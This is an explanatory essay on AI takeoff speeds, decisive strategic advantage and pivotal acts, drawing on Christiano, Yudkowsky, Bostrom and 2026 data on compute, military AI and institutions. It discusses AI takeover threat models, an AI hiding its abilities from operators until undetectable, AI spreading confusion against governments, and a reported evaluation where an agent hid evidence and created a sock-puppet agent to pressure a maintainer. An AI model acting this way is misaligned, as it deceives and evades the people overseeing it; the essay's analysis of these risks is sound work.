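# Gradual AI Takeoff and Whether Any Single Actor Gets a Moment for Decisive Action

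## What do takeoff, decisive advantage and pivotal act mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how this period will go, partly because some plans for surviving it depend on the answer. Those plans assume that one actor, such as a company or a government, will at some point be powerful enough to settle the outcome with a single action. Some researchers expect no such point if progress is gradual. They think pre-superintelligent AI, which is powerful enough to matter economically or militarily but falls short of superintelligence, will already have changed the world and strengthened everybody else.

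### Takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for when this has happened are usually ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

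Recent work tends to use more concrete endpoints. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development under restraint, defines takeoff as the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it estimates that this period would last 18 months, a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, if a company went at full speed and put half its computing power into making models more capable.

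None of this determines when takeoff begins. Someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect it to improve gradually from there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about even the most aggressive forecasts.

People use "slow" and "fast" for at least three properties of a takeoff: how much calendar time it takes, how smoothly capability rises, and how much the world has changed by the time superintelligence arrives. Each can vary while the others stay the same.

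In a gradual (or continuous) takeoff, each AI system is only somewhat better than the last, so slightly less powerful AI comes before very powerful AI. The steps may still follow one another quickly, so the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats continuity and speed as separate questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with time. Once AI can do expert-level machine-learning research, research effort could grow so fast that capabilities jump within a short time, even while rising smoothly relative to those inputs.

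*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares a continuous but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. Alexander was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

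### Christiano's growth test

It is harder to measure how much the world has changed before superintelligence arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reproduces his wording.

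The four-year interval must be "complete", meaning it ends before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise, any one-year doubling would normally satisfy the test, because a four-year span that contains it would show a doubling too.

Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
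| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly the present. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore means four years of the world economy growing about six times as fast as it does now, followed by even faster growth. The word "slow" has misled many people, and "gradual" is the better word.

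Smooth technical progress can still fail the test, so even "gradual" does not quite match it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and has the AI part grow faster until it dominates. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. At the start of the fourth year, output is about 79% above its level four years earlier. Output therefore doubles within one year before it has doubled over any four-year period, and this takeoff counts as fast under the test, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

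Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test can also give different results if AI systems improve long before they are used. Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities may rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Output would then reflect little of that progress.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*). Sotala separates this idea from takeoff speed, because a sudden leap to superintelligence would be one way to get such an advantage, but perhaps not the only one.

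Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world the owner faces. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what was enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may also have to withstand every attack that others could make, now or later.

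Great capability alone does not give anyone a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) imagines an AI program whose copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity but work for many different owners. Nobody in that world has a decisive advantage, because the copies do not act as one side. Grace also distinguishes the advantage from what its holder might do with it. One possible result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the global level that is strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

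*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of this view expect a lead in AI research to compound until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to turn that lead into weapons and defences good enough to neutralise its opponents cheaply and at little risk. It could then, for example, stop all other AI programmes by force.

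In the older picture, one project leaps ahead in an otherwise ordinary world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated this idea with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with various people improving various technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought human-like AI would reach superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. In Alexander's sketch of such a leap, conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away, and whoever had the first system would have complete control over what followed. Bostrom's book worked out how a modest lead could become an overwhelming one. By Grace's summary, leading projects in some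 past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The advantage this gives depends on how fast capability grows. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its pursuer if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A rival could therefore have begun its own takeoff and still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. Bostrom thought the winner might even be a small team, if most of the necessary insights were already public and only had to be put together.

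### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Yudkowsky thought that a careful project in the lead would have to use that lead for a pivotal act. A pivotal act is one large action by one actor that moves humanity off a dangerous path, usually by stopping all rival AI projects. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to a 2015 entry on the website Arbital, and says that it caught on when MIRI released a set of conversations from 2021. The Arbital entry reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky wanted to keep people from stretching it to cover any useful contribution, such as a paper on how self-driving cars will affect unemployment.

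Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning to disable the world's graphics processing units, the chips on which most companies train and run their AI models. He does not advocate doing this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power the task would take and, as he wrote in a comment under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), to be frank that such acts are scary. He also considered a non-destructive example, in which an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. This would give them centuries to work on AI safety while everyone else had weeks or months.

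A project that has built a safe AI might want to do something so drastic because the safety of its own AI does not protect it from everyone else's. Suppose several less careful projects are six months behind. If one of them then builds an AI that escapes control and destroys civilisation, the careful project has gained only those six months. Yudkowsky therefore reasons that somebody has to use the safe AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

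He adds that there are "no pivotal weak acts". An AI that is safe only because it is too weak to do damage would also be too weak to stop every other AI project in the world, and if humans could stop those projects themselves, they would not need to wait for AI. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts this point but draws a different lesson about who should act.

A pivotal process, in Critch's terminology, brings about the same change of path as a pivotal act, but through many actors and many steps. Setting up worldwide defences against rogue AI would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed them, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of them in place.

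### The clean moment

A pivotal act needs what we can call a "clean moment", when one actor has the power to settle the outcome, knows it has this power, and faces conditions close enough to those it planned for.

Power means something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The actor must be able to carry out the act despite resistance and prevent opponents from undoing it.

Recognition is a separate condition because relative strength can be hard to judge, even for the stronger side. In the discussion under Grace's guide, readers disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. One thought an early attack on Soviet cities, quickly followed by more bombs, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and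 that losing a few cities would more likely have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. An American president in 1945 would have had to decide without the almost seventy years of hindsight these readers had.

The condition about the world is that the plan's assumptions still hold. A plan to disable the world's AI chips takes for granted roughly where the chips are, who guards them and what the guards can do. Even an actor that is strong enough, and knows it, could find that these things have changed since it made the plan.

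In the single-project picture, all three conditions hold: the leap gives the project the power, it is too large for the project to overlook, and it ends before the rest of the world has had time to change. By contrast, Alexander describes the gradual case as one with many opportunities to influence events but no real locus of control, and Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before stronger AI arrives.

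## Why would a gradual takeoff leave no clean moment for decisive action?

The main early case for a gradual takeoff is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay that contains the growth test. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, it revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Most of the essay concerns economic growth. But Christiano also expected that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring military capabilities almost as great, and an argument about power follows from that. In its strongest form it has four premises:

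1. Before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone builds a slightly worse version of it.
2. The slightly worse version is useful, so people deploy it.
3. By the time the very powerful AI exists, rival companies and states therefore hold tools nearly as strong.
4. An actor who wants to settle the outcome with one act must overpower this strengthened world, which is much harder than overpowering today's.

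If all four hold, no actor gets a clean moment.

Suppose an AI with a strength of 100, on some invented scale, could overpower today's world. Someone will build an AI with a strength of 90 first, and it will spread. By the time the AI of 100 arrives, the world is full of 90s, and overpowering it might take a strength of 200. But an AI of 180 comes before the AI of 200 and spreads too, and the same pattern repeats at every level of capability. The leader is always ahead, but never by enough to overpower everyone else. This pattern breaks if one generation is still confined to its maker when a much stronger one arrives, so the argument depends on how quickly weaker systems spread as well as on how smoothly AI improves.

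### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano's basic reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually manage it earlier. He expected many people to compete at making AI more useful. His point would matter little if a single group were working on AI and released nothing until it was finished.

Christiano also expected usefulness to rise smoothly because developers have to trade off the qualities they want in a system, such as how many kinds of task it can do and how fast it runs. At any time there is a set of best available compromises, known as the Pareto frontier, where a developer can improve one quality only by giving up some of another. He thought this frontier would probably move outwards continuously as people worked on it.

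Even a much better design doesn't have to cause a sudden jump in capability. Suppose narrow programs do a job with a quality of 50 and gain 5 points a year, while a new, more general design starts at 10 and triples every year. People keep using the narrow programs until the general design catches up about 1.6 years later, at a quality of 58. The best available tool then improves much faster, but without jumping. It would jump if nobody worked on the general design until it could score 90 as soon as someone built it. But with many competitors, someone is likely to notice the design when it scores 30 and invest in it.

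A reader commenting on the essay suggested that AI performance could still leap if the last missing piece were an algorithm that needs far fewer steps than its predecessors. The reader had seen such an algorithm in unpublished research but thought it too niche to matter commercially. The reader guessed that such leaps are fairly common on problems that almost nobody works on, but happen at most once or twice in history on problems that many people care about. If that is right, it supports Christiano's argument, since few problems now attract more people and money than general AI.

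Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. In a line-by-line response to the essay in 2021, which led to a debate with Christiano, he said that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance despite containing very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology. Christiano replied six days later, in a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess engine quality over time and consider whether the arrival of neural networks would appear as a noticeable jump. Chess is arguably a better guide to a crowded field than Go is, because programmers had competed at computer chess for decades.

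Even when AI helps improve AI, the feedback starts small. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. More advanced systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AI that can do anything humans do could by definition do all of it. Progress accelerates, possibly by a great deal, but an AI that does half the work still comes before one that does all of it.

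### The chimpanzee comparison

The best historical evidence for a jump comes from biology. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build nuclear plants. If a small change in a brain can have such a large effect, perhaps a small change in an AI can too.

Christiano's answer is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence, or for being useful in any human sense. He wrote that the traits evolution selects for change continuously, but other traits can change extremely rapidly. AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness all along. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for cultural ability, the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and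 build on it. The second is that human developers, unlike evolution, will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The first might be false, for example, if a few simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture, because even steady selection for it could then have produced a rapid change.

Christiano also gave a limit on how much anyone can learn from the comparison. Suppose that, before looking at chimpanzees, someone assigns probability *p* to his story that evolution would have produced an abrupt jump even if intelligence improves smoothly when someone is working on it. The jump then had a probability of at least *p* if intelligence is smooth in this way, and at most 1 if it is inherently jumpy. Observing the jump can therefore multiply the odds in favour of jumpy intelligence by at most 1/*p*. If *p*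 is 50%, the odds can at most double, which would raise a 20% probability of jumpy intelligence to about 33%.

Yudkowsky replied that the comparison is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds genes, not too many at a time, yet it turned something like a chimpanzee into an animal that can master nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of its ancestors needed. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must bring large gains across many fields at once. He accused Christiano of treating smoothness as the default and then explaining away the one case that contradicts it.

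Yudkowsky's reply gives a good reason to think that such changes exist, but it does not show that developers who test for usefulness at every step would come across them all at once. Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump but adds little evidence against one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* ended with only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff. Christiano, replying to another critic, put the chance of a fast takeoff, as his growth test defines it, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10% to 20%.

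### How weaker AI would strengthen everybody else

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He was imagining strategies that play out in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while he thought other people were imagining a world much like that of 2018, "except that someone is about to get a decisive strategic advantage". In Christiano's world, a leader faces armies, companies and security services that have spent years building AI into their work, rather than ones that have barely begun to use it.

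Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI systems would come first, but doubted they would matter. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. A design with nearly all the right ideas may have almost none of the effect, so Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

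He thought that thresholds matter even more when someone has a reason to hide. An AI that can conceal only 95% of what it is doing from its operators would be caught if it did anything suspicious, so it will wait until it can conceal everything. The operators also have a reason to hide what their AI can do. If it can do alarming things but cannot yet save the world, demonstrating it would bring them little but unwelcome attention, so they wait too.

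This objection applies more to conflict than to ordinary work, which has few sharp thresholds. A coding assistant that is 90% as good as the best one is still worth paying for. Conflict has more such thresholds. A first strike that destroys 95% of an enemy's nuclear missiles could still be suicidal, while one that destroys all of them might win a war. So weaker AI seems more likely to spread through the economy than to give rivals the specific abilities they would need to resist a decisive act.

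Still, rivals do not depend on the leader to sell them AI, because they are building their own. In May, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described powerful AI as the work of "a variety of actors in a variety of countries", locked in commercial and geopolitical competition. Rivals can also steal the leader's AI. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 interview, Christiano said that if a company produced very powerful AI and delayed its deployment for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. He wanted the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they could secure both. Such theft would give rivals nearly equal tools even if the leader deployed nothing, so poor security supports the third premise even where the second fails.

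The fourth premise is a particular problem for a careful project. In the discussion under *Takeoff speeds*, one reader pointed out that making an AI safe probably makes it less capable. After a fast takeoff this may not matter, because the safe AI only has to stop other people from building dangerous ones, and its strongest opponents are humans. If takeoff is slow enough, several superintelligences may be in use by then, some of them unsafe, and the safe AI would have to compete with them despite its reduced capability.

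### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, often without distinguishing them. Each denies one of the conditions for a clean moment: nobody will have the power to settle the outcome, nobody will recognise the moment when they have that power, and any plan will be out of date when the moment comes.

The claim that nobody will have the power to act decisively depends on all four premises, and the third must hold in a strict form, with rivals' tools close enough to the leader's to resist an attack. Being close on a benchmark or in the market may not be enough. If the second-best AI always loses to the best one, the leader has the power to act, however gradually both developed. Rivals must also be using their tools for defence before the attack.

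The moment for decisive action can pass without anyone recognising it even if only the first of the four premises holds. Suppose a company's internal models slowly pull ahead of everyone else's, and nobody outside knows how far. At some point the company could disable all its rivals. The premise that rivals have comparable tools would then be false, and so would the conclusion that nobody will have the power to act decisively. But if each model is only somewhat better than the last, the company cannot tell from any single release that it has reached that point, partly because the point depends on defences it cannot see.

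In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly does not expect a particular minute at which AI self-improvement starts or humans lose the ability to change course. He still finds it useful to speak of a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer affect how things turn out. Such a point can exist even if it is hard to identify around the time it occurs.

AI systems could also deliberately make the moment for decisive action harder to see. Christiano raised this possibility in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks on AI risk that he gave in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he imagined a government taking dramatic action to shut down AI or reassert control while an AI system spreads confusion about what is happening. An ordinary person could not tell whether AI had caused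 the problem, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. The government in this example may well have the power to act, but neither it nor the public can clearly tell what is happening.

A small example of such deception already exists. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a case Christiano took from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. This is the method Christiano worries about, though deceiving a government is far harder than deceiving one maintainer.

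Christiano expected in 2018 that a slow takeoff would make it quite obvious that AI was going to transform the world, well before AI could kill everyone. Policymakers would see system after system and have some time to understand them. This should help them notice that the stakes are high, but it would help less with judging, in any particular month, whether one actor had become strong enough to overpower the rest.

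The claim that plans will be out of date depends on the first two premises, that weaker AI comes first and that people deploy it. It holds even if one actor is far ahead of its rivals. Suppose a government plans today to disable the world's AI chips, and in a few years is easily strong enough to do so and knows it. By then hospitals, power grids and its own army may run on those chips. The government could still carry out the plan, but doing so would cause enormous damage that the plan didn't allow for.

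A commenter on the 2021 debate argued that if takeoff is smooth, as in Christiano's picture, you can't carefully plan a pivotal act on the assumption that the strategic landscape will be roughly the same when you are able to carry it out. Surprising events may change part of the landscape first and make different actions feasible. The commenter suspected that some people agree with Christiano because his world seems rosier and more comprehensible. The commenter found it potentially more frightening, because simple machine-learning systems that run out of control could kill everyone before anyone builds an AI that improves itself. Even if people solve that problem, the self-improving AI may still kill them unless they also have a plan for it.

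The same commenter allowed that surprises might not matter to someone whose plan could withstand them, so the strength of this conclusion depends on the plan. A plan that relies on the location of particular data centres will become outdated quickly, but one based on many governments wanting to avoid extinction may last longer. In 2022, Christiano rejected planning for pivotal acts.

Preparing a separate plan for each simple scenario doesn't help much. A reply in the discussion under *Takeoff speeds* compared this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. If each plan works in only one simple scenario, there is little reason to expect any of them to work in the more complicated real one. Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to timing. He thinks a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives after 2027,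 because it might arrive in 2027. He also thinks a plan is bad if it assumes arrival in 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

### How fast a gradual takeoff could be

Christiano expected a slow takeoff to take only a few years, with the world changing so quickly that people "could easily drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Some readers of his essay, however, took "slow" to mean that human-level robots would walk around for decades while society adapted. Others associated slow takeoff with the idea that there was no need to worry because the usual institutions would handle it.

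Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means faster progress, in the sense that AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, because "sooner" means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later. Plotted by calendar date, he said, the slow-takeoff curve should start to rise a little before the fast-takeoff curve peaks, and reach the same height afterwards.

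Some people do expect a leisurely takeoff, but their view differs from Christiano's. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not particularly worried about existential risk now expect human-level AI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. To make the disagreement concrete, she suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Someone who answers "one or two" has a reason to be relaxed about takeoff that Christiano did not offer.

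By November 2026 Christiano was warning that disaster could come much sooner. He opened the Hinton Lectures with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next" three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He put much of the risk late in that period, but saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In the interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at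 about one in three if nobody slows down.

These statements are mainly about when superintelligence will arrive, and none of them withdraws the 2018 argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. Christiano did say that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth, but he was arguing that people will probably need to slow the process down, so he seems to have meant that the transition will be turbulent. Capability could still rise continuously during a turbulent transition.

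Christiano's forecasts do leave less room for the growth he once expected to see first. Suppose a takeover happened in November 2029, and world output had grown by about 3% in the first of the preceding four years. To double over the four years, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three, more than seven times the rate the IMF projects for 2027. A takeover within three years would therefore most likely come before any four-year doubling, in a world that AI had changed much less than the one he described in 2018. He now considers that outcome about as likely as not if nobody slows down. It would not strictly count as a fast takeoff under his test, since output might not have doubled in a single year either.

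Christiano always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance, so the numbers are not a complete reversal. His biggest short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research work. Even then, slightly weaker systems would still come before stronger ones, but they might come only weeks before, giving rival companies and states very little time to adopt them.

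## How could AI short of superintelligence change economies, militaries and institutions first?

Christiano's argument depends on weaker AI changing who holds power before stronger AI arrives. Companies and governments have used weaker AI for several years, so there is some evidence of how far that change has gone.

### Economies

AI short of superintelligence shifts economic power mainly by making people depend on it. Once a company has moved its programming or customer service onto an AI model, going back is slow and expensive, so the model's supplier can raise its prices or change its terms. The supplier depends on whoever owns the data centres, and the owners depend on whoever makes the chips. Whichever of these businesses is hardest to replace has the most bargaining power.

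In 2026 that was probably the chipmaker. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 75%. Customers therefore paid around four times what the products cost to make, which they would be unlikely to do if they had a good alternative.

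Smaller buyers account for a growing share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but some of the chips they buy still serve the same few leading AI developers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits these sales into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Sales to the smaller buyers had nearly tripled in a year, which implies that their share rose from about 31% to 44%. But some smaller clouds rent chips to the leading developers. CoreWeave, for example, became a supplier to Anthropic in April, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an estimate by a research group that tracks trends in AI.

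Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on track to spend more on capital projects by the third quarter than their operations brought in. To keep building, companies in that position need money from lenders and investors, who would lose a great deal if anyone disabled the chips and so have a strong reason to resist it.

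The computing capacity that this money buys is still growing quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Newer chips are also better at running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

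Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. The calculation estimates how many agents the hardware could run, which may be far more than anyone finds useful work for.

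Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Google competes with both of them. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. If OpenAI or Anthropic tried to use its AI to overpower everyone else, the owners of these rented machines could switch them off, but only if they noticed in time.

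The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power may grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Suppose these two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase it a third faster each year than the world as a whole. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. For now, several rivals are building at a similar scale. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites serving Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have held the record, according to Epoch AI.

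Computing power is much more concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that China is more exposed to disruption of the chip supply chain, though smugglers appear to have brought about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, based on trade data.

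Economic change has therefore made a decisive act harder for any single AI company, because each depends on its competitors' hardware. It has probably made one easier for the American government, because most of the world's AI chips are on American territory. It has also made disabling all the chips, Yudkowsky's example of such an act, more damaging, whoever does it.

### Militaries

AI can strengthen an army by helping it analyze the information it already collects, which can widen the gap between strong and weak states because those with many satellites and sensors benefit most. It can also narrow that gap by making weapons cheaper, since cheap drones are most valuable to states that cannot afford bombers.

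AI for intelligence analysis and targeting has mostly widened the gap between the United States and its opponents. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to search drone footage with software, now combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers identify targets. In 2025 NATO bought a version from the American company Palantir for its military command. The advantage has spread from the United States to its allies but not to its opponents, and the allies depend on an American company for it. The Department of Defense has been more careful about its own dependence. In the summer of 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so none of them became its only supplier.

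Drones have done more for the weaker side. In June 2025 Ukraine used small, cheap drones to damage or destroy long-range bombers at Russian airfields, one of them more than four thousand kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said that AI guided some drones when they lost contact with their pilots. The attack relied mainly on secrecy and human pilots, so it is weak evidence about AI, but it is stronger evidence that a state with little money can hurt a nuclear power's strategic forces. Better software should reduce the need for skilled pilots. However, Ukraine and Russia both depend on China for many drone parts.

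The ability to attack and defend computer systems spreads fastest, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. Epoch AI finds that the best of these are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai broke into a widely used web browser without human help. Such an attack previously took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

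A rival can also use a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running an open-weight model on their own machines.

So far, the spread of these abilities has caused less visible harm than one might fear. In polls from June and September 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. A poll of individuals would miss most attacks on armies and companies, but the result is evidence against the idea that cheap AI hacking has already overwhelmed ordinary defences. Defenders also have AI, and whoever has the best closed model can look for flaws in common software months before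 an equally good open-weight model appears.

The gap of six or seven months matters greatly to an actor attempting decisive action, because a plan to disable every rival by cyberattack would have to succeed while the leader's model was still clearly better than anything the defenders had. How much advantage the gap gives depends on how fast capability is growing, as with the six-month lead in Bostrom's account.

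Automation may eventually also help a decisive actor by making it less dependent on people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government holds power through soldiers, police and intelligence officers, who can refuse its orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. A president who ordered the seizure of the world's AI chips today would need many thousands of people to obey, but would need far fewer with automated forces. Armies still consist overwhelmingly of people, so this check on drastic action remains mostly in place.

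As of late 2026, military AI has probably made it slightly harder to overpower a well-armed state, because drones and cyber tools give the weaker side cheap ways to hit back. This effect is small compared with that of nuclear weapons, which remain the main obstacle.

### Institutions

Institutions start to change when people let AI make or prepare decisions that used to need a person. Some of the clearest figures come from scientific research. Epoch AI found that researchers acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal review) in August 2026, up from 4% in April. They credited AI with a substantial contribution in 6% of the preprints. Some of the rise may come from researchers becoming more willing to admit using AI, since work habits rarely change that much in four months.

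Governments have delegated less, at least openly. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised it would rid government contracts of corruption. He remained formally responsible for Diella. Delegation is harder to detect when an official still signs every decision but no longer has the time or knowledge to disagree with the AI that drafted it.

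In election campaigns, AI makes persuasion cheaper and makes it harder for voters to tell what is real. In October 2025, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaking words that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet but had not said on camera. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

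Any campaign can buy such tools, so they do not obviously favour one side. They could add to the confusion Christiano warned about. A government seeking public support for drastic action against AI would have to show people evidence of the danger, and many would have good reason to suspect the evidence was fake.

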